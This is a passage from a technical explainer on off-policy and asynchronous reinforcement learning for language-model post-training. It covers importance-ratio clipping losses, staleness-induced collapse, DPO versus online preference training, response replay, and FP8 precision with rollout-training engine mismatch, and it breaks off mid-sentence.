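With s = 0.1 and 500 tokens, the variance is 147, and 1,000 weighted responses are about as useful as 7 fresh ones. With s = 0.02, the variance is 0.22 for 500 tokens but about 270 for 14,000. Exact correction is therefore much harder for long reasoning than for short chat responses.

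### Clipping, capping and averaging

Practical methods reduce variance by allowing some *bias*, an error that doesn't average out. Most start by weighting each token by its own ratio instead of the whole response's ratio. This corrects for the choice of that token, but not for the fact that the current policy might not have written the preceding text and might continue differently afterwards.

PPO's clipping adds a further bias because it ignores tokens whose probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction. This affects rare tokens most, since the limit applies to the ratio of the new probability to the old. A token that goes from 1% to 1.3% has a ratio of 1.3, beyond the usual limit of 1.2, while one that goes from 90% to 99% has a ratio of only 1.1. PPO also sets no upper limit on the ratio for tokens in bad responses, so they keep their full weight however high it is.

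CISPO, a loss that the developers of MiniMax-M1 introduced, caps the ratio instead of dropping the token. The gradient of the token's log-probability gets the weight

min(ρ, cap) × A,

where A is the advantage. Every token with a nonzero advantage still contributes, but those above the cap count for less than they should.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, a two-sided mask that drops every token whose ratio is outside a set range. The table shows the weight each rule gives a token's gradient.

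| Advantage | Ratio | PPO, ε = 0.2 | CISPO, cap of 5 | Mask, range 0.7–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| +1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The last row shows the gap in PPO. Such tokens are rare with fresh data but become more common as responses get older.

GSPO gives the whole response one ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios. In the 500-token example, this is 1.02 instead of 20,000. Averaging removes most of the noise, but the result is no longer the correct weight for the response. GSPO also discards every token in a response whose ratio is outside the limits, and those limits have to be very tight. Khatri and colleagues got their best results with an upper limit of 1.005, so a good response with a ratio of 1.02 would contribute nothing to training.

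### Which design and loss worked best

Khatri and colleagues compared these options on mathematics with automatic checkers, using their 8-billion-parameter model. PipelineRL reached about the same ceiling as PPO-off-policy-k with less compute. They attribute this to chips spending less time idle and to fresher data, because new weights are used even for half-written responses. They also varied how many updates ahead of the generating chips the trainer could get. Limits of 4 and 8 tied for best, so the exact number probably matters little in this range.

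The paper is inconsistent about whether the choice of design changes the ceiling. An appendix describes it as one of the few choices that do. But when the researchers put PPO-off-policy-8 back into their finished recipe, the fitted ceiling stayed within the 0.02 margin of error. Those runs lasted about four times as long as the early comparison, so they are better evidence that the design mainly affects speed.

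The choice of loss followed a similar pattern. In the shorter runs, CISPO and GSPO had much higher ceilings than DAPO's version of PPO clipping. In the finished recipe, replacing CISPO with DAPO's loss barely changed the ceiling but lowered B, the steepness of the curve, from 2.01 to 1.77.

CISPO is also easier to tune. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave similar results, while changing the upper clipping limit in DAPO's loss changed the ceiling itself. GSPO tolerated different limits once they had the right order of magnitude, but several runs diverged partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8-billion-parameter model but not the larger Scout. (Ratios can be slightly wrong even for fresh responses, because generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights.)

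### When stale training collapses

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how much staleness a training run can tolerate. The chips generating responses loaded new weights once every S updates, so staleness rose from 0 to S − 1 and then reset. They used ordinary GRPO with no further correction for staleness, a constant learning rate η and mathematics problems with checked answers. They counted a run as collapsed when its training reward dropped suddenly and severely.

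The table shows the number of updates before collapse. The results were the same for Llama-3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on S × η. In this table, every run with a product of at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ was stable, and every run with a product of at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ collapsed. The largest stable learning rate is therefore roughly proportional to 1/S, so doubling S roughly halves it.

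The learning rate alone determines when an unstable run collapses. The number of updates before collapse multiplied by the learning rate η was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in every case except Qwen3-8B. That model, which the team tested only at S = 16, collapsed at twice that product with the three higher learning rates and was stable at 10⁻⁷.

The optimiser largely evens out the size of the gradients, so each update moves the weights by an amount roughly proportional to η. Over S updates, the policy can move up to about S × η away from the one that generated the responses. The researchers propose that above a threshold, the error from stale data keeps pushing the policy in the direction it was already moving, and that it then drifts at a steady speed until the old responses no longer give a useful gradient. This would explain both patterns, but it assumes that the drift keeps the same direction after the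 generating chips load new weights.

Suppose the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trains stably with S = 16 and η = 10⁻⁷, and its developer wants to raise S to 64.

- Keeping η at 10⁻⁷ gives a product of 6.4 × 10⁻⁶. The run should collapse after 320 updates, so a trial of 200 updates could look perfectly healthy.
- Lowering η to 6 × 10⁻⁸ gives 3.84 × 10⁻⁶. This is still unstable, and it only delays the collapse to about 530 updates.
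- Lowering η to 4 × 10⁻⁸ gives 2.56 × 10⁻⁶, the highest product that was stable in longer tests of about 1,400 updates at S = 32.

At 4 × 10⁻⁸, each update changes the policy less than before, so the run may need about 2.5 times as many updates. Raising S to 64 then saves time only if it makes each update more than 2.5 times faster, which seems unlikely.

Monitoring the gradients gives little warning of a collapse. Successive gradients point in increasingly similar directions as one approaches, but close to the stability boundary this happened only around the time the reward fell.

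The example extrapolates beyond the tested range of S, and most settings had only one run. The collapse times are also less precise than they look, because the team could detect a collapse only when the generating chips loaded new weights. With S = 32, the earliest time it could record was 32 updates.

The thresholds don't carry over to other training recipes. Khatri and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 updates with a learning rate η of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a limit S of 8 updates. The product of S and η was 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the learning rate summed over all updates was 3.7 × 10⁻³, more than 50 times the sum at which Qwen3-8B collapsed. The run, which used CISPO and several other stabilising measures, stayed stable. The more general advice is to adjust S and η together and to test a setting for as long as the real run will last.

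A collapse could be harder to notice with a learned reward, because a reward model might give nonsense a high score. But chat responses are shorter, so their importance ratios should vary less. An old response's score also stays valid as long as the reward model is frozen.

### Corrections for very old responses

He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, address the bias that comes from clipping each response separately. Their method, GMC-GRPO, uses whole-response ratios but limits only their average within a group. For example, eight responses might have these ratios:

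0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.6, 6.0.

The eight ratios average 1.5. Dropping every response with a ratio above 1.2 removes the last two, which have 63% of the total weight. GMC-GRPO instead multiplies all eight ratios by 0.8, which lowers the average to 1.2 and removes only 20% of the weight. The responses keep their relative influence, so the group's gradient still points in the same direction. The expected ratio is 1, so the average of a large group rarely exceeds the limit if the old and current policies are still fairly similar.

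The researchers tested this on mathematics with Qwen3 models. With every response 128 updates old, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 59.0% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 55.4% when they clipped each response separately and 35.3% with ordinary GRPO. In a simulation where longer responses arrived later and were about 140 updates old on average, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 59.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 58.0% with separate clipping and 36.1% with GRPO. Without delay, all three methods performed about equally well on the smallest model. These delays far exceed the limit of 8 that Khatri and colleagues used, so the benefit may be small in a well-run system.

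Hu, Zhou and colleagues correct the advantages as well as the weights. Suppose a token begins a proof by induction. The old policy usually made mistakes in the rest of such proofs, but the current policy handles them well. The token's ratio may be 1, yet its advantage is still low because the old policy wrote what followed. Their method, COPC, multiplies each later change in a critic's prediction by a clipped importance ratio, so continuations that have become more likely count for more in the advantage. COPC also applies the two-sided mask.

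The tests of COPC used mathematics problems with a Python tool and factual questions with a search tool, all with known answers. Adding the correction to the advantages raised the average score from 48.1% to 50.3% in mathematics and from 40.8% to 44.6% in search. It also prevented a late collapse in the search runs. Final accuracy on AIME 2025 was similar at staleness 8 and 64. In mathematics, a step took 239 seconds with the correction, compared with 237 for asynchronous PPO without it and 411 for synchronous PPO.

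The mask and the correction to the advantages need to be tuned together, because loosening the correction improved accuracy when the mask was strict but reduced it when the mask was loose.

All of these ratios require the probability that the old policy gave to each token. The system has to record that probability, send it to the trainer and match it to the right token, which gets complicated when several versions of the policy contribute to one response. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose ASymPO, which uses only the current policy's probabilities.

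ASymPO starts from a simple loss without ratios, in which each response contributes its advantage times its average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a good response has an advantage of +0.5 and an average of 0.3, while a bad one has an advantage of −0.5 and, because the policy has since moved away from it, an average of 2.0. Their contributions are +0.15 and −1.0, so training mostly pushes the policy away from a response it is already unlikely to write. ASymPO divides each response's loss by its current average, which makes the contributions +0.5 and −0.5. This keeps old bad responses from dominating the update, but it doesn't estimate what the current policy would learn from its own responses.

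### Agents and single rollouts

Comparing responses within a group creates extra staleness when their completion times differ widely, as they do for agents that use tools. Suppose eight attempts at a coding task take between 10 and 60 minutes, and the trainer makes an update every 5 minutes. The trainer can't compute the fastest attempt's advantage until the slowest finishes 50 minutes later, which makes the fastest attempt another 10 updates old.

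Hou and colleagues generate only one response per prompt, so the trainer can use it as soon as it is finished. Their method, SAO, brings back the critic to provide a baseline. Because a poor critic would make the updates very noisy, they first train it on a large amount of data, then update it twice for every policy update. They also freeze its attention layers because they traced unstable training to them. When they compute advantages, they skip the text that tools return, since the policy didn't write it.

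They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with a Python tool and on software tasks. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps in mathematics.

| Accuracy | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, best before collapse | 84.2% | 54.8% | – |
| GRPO with two-sided mask | 93.5% | 70.8% | 27.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 29.8% |

Most of the gain in mathematics came from the mask, which adds almost no overhead. Single rollouts with a critic added about 4 points, but the difference appeared only after about 400 steps. The critic also uses much of the memory that GRPO had saved, so for shorter tasks it makes sense to try the mask first. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used SAO in its agent training.

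## Learning from old responses

Generating and scoring a response usually takes longer than training on it, so developers have reason to use each response more than once. They can make several updates on one batch, mix responses from earlier batches into new ones (*replay*), or train on a fixed dataset and generate nothing. Each option requires less generation than the one before, but its data is also less like what the current policy would generate.

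On the example chip, a step without a critic takes 16.4 seconds, of which the policy update takes 3.8. A second update on the same responses adds only another 3.8 seconds, so it is worthwhile if it improves the policy at least 23% as much as a full step with new responses would. That threshold is low, and it is even lower for long reasoning, where generation takes a larger share of the time. The main risk is overfitting to the batch.

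### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, sits at the far end of the scale. It trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and needs no separate reward model. The derivation starts from the standard objective, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. For a given prompt, the policy that maximises it is

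π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response, but one can rearrange the equation to give the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

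−log σ(β log(π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)) − β log(π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r))),

with y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. With β = 0.1, if the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 5 since the start and the rejected one's has fallen by 5, the difference is 1 and the loss is 0.31.

DPO removes generation, the reward model and the critic from training. Because the responses never change, the trainer can also compute the reference model's probabilities once and then unload that model. For 32,000 response tokens on the example chip, the reference model's pass takes 1.3 seconds and the update takes 3.8 seconds, compared with 21.5 seconds for a PPO step.

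The weakness is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses. It is also 0.31 if the chosen response's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected one's by 20, and the lost probability has to go to some other response. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a minimal example with three possible responses and one preference pair, in which the first response beats the second:

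| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The dataset contains no comparisons involving response 3. PPO avoids response 3 because the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates, and it is infinite for a response that the reference model would never write. DPO evaluates its implicit penalty only on the responses in the dataset.

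*Online DPO* applies the DPO loss to new pairs of responses. The current policy generates two responses to each prompt, and a reward model picks the better one. Training therefore requires generation and a reward model again, but still no critic.

### How much staleness preference training tolerates

The best evidence on old responses in preference training comes from *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts. As in the overoptimisation experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a large "gold" reward model, here with 6.7 billion parameters, replaced human raters. The researchers used it to relabel a dataset of summary pairs, then trained a smaller proxy reward model on the new labels. The policies were Pythia models with 410 million parameters or more. The main measure was how often the gold model scored a policy's summary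 above the one a person had written. The researchers tracked KL through the starting model's perplexity on the policy's summaries, which measures how improbable they are under that model.

The experiments varied staleness by having the policy generate N mini-batches of 512 responses at once and then making one update on each. With N = 1, every update used fresh responses. With N = 64, the last update in each round used responses generated 63 updates earlier, and the policy generated only four times in the 256-update run. All runs trained on the same number of responses and used each mini-batch once, so the comparison separates the effect of the responses' age from the effect of reusing them.

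PPO's win rate was highest at N = 1, almost as high at N = 2, and fell roughly with the logarithm of N. But when the researchers plotted win rate against KL, every run lay on the same curve. Old responses slowed PPO's progress along the curve but didn't make it drift further for a given gain in win rate. If that holds generally, training on old responses takes more updates to reach the same win rate, and a developer can weigh those extra updates directly against the time saved on each one.

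Online DPO held up much better than PPO or RLOO when trained on old responses. At N = 4 it reached a higher win rate at a lower KL than the other methods, and at N = 64 it was the only one that still learned a reasonable amount. One possible reason was that it trains on two responses to each prompt. To check, the researchers tried fine-tuning on the better of two responses, but performance still fell as the responses got older. The contrast between a better and a worse response therefore seems to matter, although the experiment doesn't show why.

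They then trained online DPO with policies of 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, keeping the reward model at 410 million. The smallest policy ended far from its best result at N = 16 and 32, while the largest stayed close to its best even at N = 64. Enlarging the reward model instead gave the same win rate at a lower KL, as Gao and his co-authors had found, but did not make training more robust to old responses. The smallest reward model gave the highest win rate at N = 64. The policy-size results are encouraging for large policies, though 2.8 billion parameters is small by current standards and the summaries were at most 128 tokens long.

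### Using idle chips, at the price of more drift

In an asynchronous system, either the generating chips or the training chips are usually idle some of the time. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested a way to use the idle time in each case.

When generation is the bottleneck, the trainer can make two or three updates on each mini-batch. With these extra updates, the 410-million- and 1-billion-parameter policies reached a higher win rate from the same number of responses. Across all three sizes, however, repeated updates led to a higher KL at the same win rate. Stale data, by contrast, did not change PPO's curve between win rate and KL.

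When training is the bottleneck, the policy can generate four responses instead of two, and the trainer can use only the best and the worst. This roughly doubled the average difference in reward between the two responses used. (The expected factor is 1.8 if scores follow a normal distribution.) The clearer signal let the researchers halve both the learning rate and the number of updates, and they reached the same gold win rate in just over half the time of ordinary asynchronous training. The KL was again higher, and the difference shrank as the policies grew but remained visible at 2.8 billion parameters.

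The extra drift didn't improve quality here, though a higher KL isn't harmful in itself. The drift may have changed the policy in ways that the summary test can't detect, or brought it closer to overoptimisation. Choosing the highest of four scores also favours responses that the reward model overrates. A developer who uses either shortcut should stop training at a chosen gold win rate rather than after the usual number of updates, and test abilities outside the training task.

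### The chatbot and mathematics runs

For a larger test, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 human-written demonstrations from the No Robots dataset. GPT-4o compared responses to the dataset's prompts, and the team trained a reward model on its choices. They then ran online DPO on 8 H100 GPUs, once synchronously and once with responses one update old. GPT-4o judged the results against human-written answers.

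| | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Before online DPO | 31.8% | 198 tokens |
| Synchronous | 57.2% | 286 tokens |
| Asynchronous | 57.2% | 291 tokens |

The two trained policies wrote responses of nearly equal length, so the comparison between them is fair. Their gain over the starting model is less certain, because both wrote much longer answers than it did and GPT-4o also supplied the preference labels. With PPO, the synchronous and asynchronous runs were similarly close, at 53.0% and 52.6%.

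The second test trained Rho-1B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a checker that compared final answers. The model solved 40.3% of the test problems before training, 52.2% after synchronous training and 52.6% after asynchronous training.

The paper describes the chatbot run as 38% faster and the mathematics run as 68% faster, but these figures can't be compared directly because the first is time saved and the second is an increase in speed. The appendix also gives different times for the chatbot run.

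| | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Time saved | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, main results (no unit given) | 230 | 142 | 38% | 62% |
| Chatbot, appendix | 213 minutes | 154 minutes | 28% | 38% |
| GSM8K | 218 minutes | 129 minutes | 41% | 69% |

The appendix figures for the chatbot look more reliable because they match the listed step times. At 21 seconds of generation and 33 of training per step, 233 steps take about 209 minutes. Perfectly overlapping the two phases would have cut this to 128 minutes, but sending weights between chips and running both phases from one Python program slowed both. The synchronous baseline also used separate chips for the two phases, so some were always idle. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that well-optimised synchronous software would probably beat their set-up.

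### Why a fixed dataset falls behind

Training on responses that are one update old barely reduces quality, but the same isn't true of responses from before training began. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared offline and online training on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs, while the online policy trained on its own responses, ranked by a proxy model that had learned from the same pairs. Both policies used IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss.

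Online training had a higher gold win rate than offline training at almost any KL, and a higher peak on all four tasks, with the largest gaps in summarisation and helpfulness. The researchers tuned the offline runs but not the online ones, which makes the gap more convincing. But they compared the methods by KL, not compute, so the result doesn't establish that online training needs less compute to reach a modest target.

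The gap is puzzling because the online policy had no additional human information. Tang's team tested several explanations:

- **More varied responses.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy offline. This closed little of the gap except in general chat. Light shuffling did no harm, so the data only had to match the policy approximately.
- **Better responses.** Pairs written by the final, much stronger online policy barely improved on the starting model. Pairs in which at least one response came from the starting model worked better.
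- **Better judgement.** Offline policies learned to tell good responses from bad ones in the dataset, with 60–70% accuracy. Online policies were below 50% on the same pairs but wrote better responses.
- **Larger policies.** Policies of up to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap, but only slowly.

The offline policies also became much less likely to write the preferred responses in their own training data, which the DPO loss permits. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports that on HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset, DPO's accuracy on held-out preference pairs kept improving while its win rate peaked and then declined. This accuracy is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training, even though it is the easiest thing to measure when training without generation.

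Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO and with *iterative DPO*, which generates and labels new responses between rounds of training. The experiments in the first two columns used learned preferences, with evaluation models that took no part in training. The experiments in the last column used program tests.

| | Dialogue score | Safe responses | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.532 | 52.1% | 15.2% |
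| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5% | 22.4% |

DPO's safety results depended heavily on its data. In an early attempt, the DPO model produced safe responses only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. On programming, the DPO model ended up writing meaningless code. On another set of programming problems, PPO did worse than the starting model until the team normalised the advantages and used larger batches. When GPT-4 judged the dialogue responses, PPO had a modest lead over DPO, winning 42% of comparisons, losing 30% and tying the rest.

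### Generating new responses now and then

A policy can avoid most of this loss without fresh responses at every update. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often the chips generating responses loaded new weights. For chat, an 8-billion-parameter reward model ranked the responses and GPT-4 judged the trained policy, while a checker did both for mathematics.

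| New weights for generation | Chat, length-controlled win rate | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Never (offline) | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Every 100 updates | – | 58.9% |
| Every 10 updates | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Every 5 updates | 78.7% | – |
| Every update | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| Every update, GRPO instead of DPO | 75.2% | 58.1% |

In mathematics, the differences between the last four runs are within the margin of error. In chat, loading weights every 10 updates kept 97% of the gain from loading them after every update, while offline training kept less than half. Between weight transfers, the generating chips can work through a large queue without waiting for the trainer.

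These results also bear on a newer dispute about what causes the gap. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) attributes much of iterative DPO's advantage to the separate preference model that labels its pairs. It proposes training such a model and then teaching its preference probabilities to the policy offline. A pair that the model rates at 55% then counts as nearly even, whereas DPO would treat one response as better. That could well make a fixed dataset more useful. But in the chat experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, the same reward model labeled the offline run's pairs, which came from the starting policy itself. The offline run still finished 30 points behind, so fresh responses must also contribute to the advantage.

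*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) warns that fixed data can also reinforce the bad habits of the model that wrote the responses. Fresh sampling has limits too. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that a policy can't learn from good behaviour it almost never produces, however many responses it generates.

Offline training remains attractive when each attempt is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes training a research agent without online interaction. The developers had the fine-tuned agent make several attempts at each task, then paired the two best with the two worst, which yielded about 21,000 pairs for DPO. Given the evidence above, starting with the agent's own attempts was sensible, and repeating the procedure after training would probably help.

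### A loss designed for old responses

Recent work on reuse comes mostly from mathematics and code, with rewards from checkers. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, avoid importance ratios altogether. Their method, OAPL, begins with the same formula as DPO but replaces the reference with the policy that generated the responses, π_old. The best policy then satisfies

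β log(π*(y)/π_old(y)) = r(y) − V, where V = β log E[exp(r/β)],

and the average is over responses from π_old. The trainer estimates V from a group of responses and minimises the squared difference between the two sides.

Suppose β = 1 and one of four responses is correct, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Then V is 0.36. The target is to make the correct response 1.9 times as likely as under π_old, and each wrong one 0.7 times as likely. Once the policy reaches these targets, the loss stops pushing. An ordinary policy gradient would go on raising and lowering the same probabilities for as long as the trainer reused the responses. (In practice the researchers use different values of β on the two sides, so the formula is a motivation more than a guarantee.)

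On competition mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, OAPL outperformed GRPO while loading new weights for generation only every 50 updates. GRPO used importance ratios and trained on responses at most one update old. OAPL was also stable when it loaded new weights every 100 updates.

In the programming test, the team went further and trained for about 400 updates before generating any new responses. They started with eight responses to every prompt and dropped prompts with no correct response. After those updates, they sampled responses to 4,000 prompts and trained on them four times. The 14-billion-parameter policy matched DeepCoder, a model trained with GRPO from the same starting point, using about 200,000 responses instead of 650,000. Counting DeepCoder's shorter early responses as half lowers its total to 580,000. The saving in generation is large, but the four passes add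 training time, and the researchers reported the best of four checkpoints on the test problems. DeepCoder was also another group's finished model rather than a matched run.

### Replay in a running system

ReFlow, a training system by Tian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ReFlow*, uses replay mainly to keep the trainer busy. When too few new responses are ready, it fills up the batch with ones it has already used, under three limits:

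1. Replayed responses make up at most half of a batch.
2. Each has half the normal weight in the loss, so together they supply at most a third of the total weight (0.25 out of 0.75) if all responses are equally long.
3. No response may come from a policy more than one version old.

Qwen3-4B learned more slowly and ended with a lower reward when training reused a fixed share of the previous step's responses without the limits.

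On up to 128 H800 GPUs, ReFlow processed 1.07–2.06 times as many tokens per second as competing systems. In one comparison, it cut the trainer's idle time from 56% to 16%. The throughput figure overstates the benefit of replay because it counts a token again each time the trainer reuses it. Plots of reward against hours are better evidence, and they show ReFlow reaching similar rewards sooner. Part of the gain comes from moving GPUs between generation and training as the workload changes, which takes under 10 seconds. Tian's team judged quality only by training reward. This is acceptable when a checker assigns the reward, but with a learned reward it would miss the extra drift that Noukhovitch and colleagues saw with repeated updates.

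### Replaying an entire run

In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved all the responses from a run of 1,000 updates and tried to retrain the starting model on them. The rewards came from automatic checks. When they repeated the original updates in the original order, which should have reproduced the run, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to nearly zero by step 100. With capped importance ratios, the replay followed the original run until about step 600, and then its accuracy dropped sharply.

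The cause they identify is the baseline. Subtracting it has no effect on the average update when the responses come from the current policy. Once tiny numerical differences have separated the replayed policy from the original one, that no longer holds, and the baseline pushes the replayed policy away from the responses in the archive. This makes the next batch fit it even less well. (Tang's team did reproduce an online run by replaying its pairs in order, but their squared loss has no such baseline.)

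Plain imitation worked. Sheng's team trained the starting model to predict every archived response, right or wrong, with one update per batch and no rewards. The model's accuracy followed that of the original run throughout training, with an average gap of 0.2 to 1.1 points on four benchmarks. The responses had to be in their original order. When the team trained on them in reverse, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 57% to 70% during the first 100 updates, while the model imitated the best policies, and then fell back to 57%.

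Most of the archive was unnecessary. Qwen models trained repeatedly to imitate only the last of the 1,000 batches came within a point of the final performance on three benchmarks. SmolLM2, a weaker model, needed the last 50 batches to get that close. This is consistent with an experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which shuffled data from an online run worked about as well as the online run itself when they replaced the contrastive loss with imitation of the preferred response.

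This method saves compute only on later models, because the original run has to be done first. Sheng and colleagues trained one model on the archives of a mathematics specialist and a logic specialist, and it performed about as well as both. They also used a 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses to train one with 0.6 billion. With a learned reward, a developer could likewise train a smaller model on the responses from a compute-intensive preference run without running the reward model again. But imitation copies whatever the first policy had learned by the end of its run, including any tricks that fooled its reward model, so it would be safer to use responses from around the peak of the gold score than from the last step.

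## Low precision and small adapters

A developer can also save compute by storing the model's numbers in fewer bits, or by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. Fewer bits mainly speed up generation, while an add-on mainly saves memory.

### Number formats

A computer stores a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give finer distinctions within it.

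| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Next number after 1 | Largest number | Size of an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.0000001 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 32 GB |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 16 GB |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 1.00098 | 65,504 | 16 GB |
| FP8 (the common E4M3 version) | 4 | 3 | 1.125 | 448 | 8 GB |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 4 GB |

Most developers train language models in BF16, which has the range of FP32 in half the space. FP8 has such a narrow range that the software must rescale the weights first. Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FP8-RL*, do this separately for each block of 128 × 128 weights. Say the largest weight in a block is 0.0896. Dividing by 0.0002 turns it into 448, the largest FP8 number. A weight of 0.05 becomes 250, which FP8 rounds to 256, so the model computes with 0.0512 instead. This rounding is *quantisation*. (INT8,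 another 8-bit format, uses evenly spaced whole numbers.)

FP8 speeds up generation because the chip has fewer bytes to read. On the example chip, reading the weights once takes 2.5 milliseconds instead of 5. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) describes a second gain: the chip's matrix units process low-precision numbers faster. This helps once the batch is large enough for arithmetic time to matter. Storing the KV cache in FP8 as well leaves room for nearly 140 responses of 8,000 tokens, instead of about 60.

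Measured gains are well short of a doubling. On H100s, Qiu and colleagues generated responses 10–20% faster with FP8 weights and arithmetic for Qwen3-8B, and 30–50% faster for a 30-billion-parameter *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. For the 8B model, an FP8 cache alone gave a 38% gain, and combining it with FP8 weights and arithmetic gave 44%. The cache helped so much because responses could run to 20,000 tokens, and the engine kept running out of memory and interrupting them. In *Jet-RL*, Xi, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured gains of 7–33%, with smaller gains when they split a model over more GPUs, which then spent more time communicating. If rollout takes 70% of a step, generating 44% faster shortens the step by 21%.

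### Same weights, different probabilities

Most systems generate responses with one program, such as vLLM, and train with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both load the same weights but compute slightly different probabilities, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. In BF16, 1 + 0.003 rounds to 1, so adding 0.003 to 1 twice still gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1.006 rounds to 1.0078. Real engines do much of their adding in higher precision, but they still round between operations, and the order of their additions varies with the batch size and the number of GPUs. The resulting differences grow from layer to layer and over a long response.

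This *engine mismatch* is separate from staleness. Suppose version 12 of the policy writes a response, and the trainer uses it to turn version 12 into version 13. The staleness is 0. But if the generating engine gave a token a probability of 0.60 and the training engine gives it 0.57, the importance ratio is already 0.95. If the trainer then makes a second update on the same response, after the first has raised its probability for the token to 0.684, the ratio is

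0.684/0.60 = (0.684/0.57) × (0.57/0.60) = 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14.

The factor of 1.2 comes from the change in the policy, and the factor of 0.95 from the mismatch. Using only fresh responses removes the first factor but not the second.

*Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drew attention to the problem. With identical weights, the generating engine gave certain tokens a probability of 1 and the training engine gave them 0. A later talk, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reported that the largest gaps grow with response length and with differences in how the two engines divide the model among GPUs. The mismatch sometimes did no visible harm on grade-school mathematics.

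A mismatch between the generating engine's probabilities and the trainer's can also ruin a run even when no response is stale. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) presents VeXact, a generating engine that reproduces the trainer's probabilities exactly. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics, with one update per batch, so every response was fresh. With vLLM, the reward on AIME 2024 problems began to fall after step 280, from 0.293 to 0.067, while with VeXact it kept rising and reached 0.534.

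In a second experiment, with GRPO and a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the usual KL estimate stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling. That estimate compares the trainer's new probabilities with its old ones, so it doesn't measure the gap between the trainer and the generating engine. A developer has to log that gap separately.

### Correcting the mismatch

Yao and colleagues keep the usual PPO or GRPO update but multiply each token's contribution by

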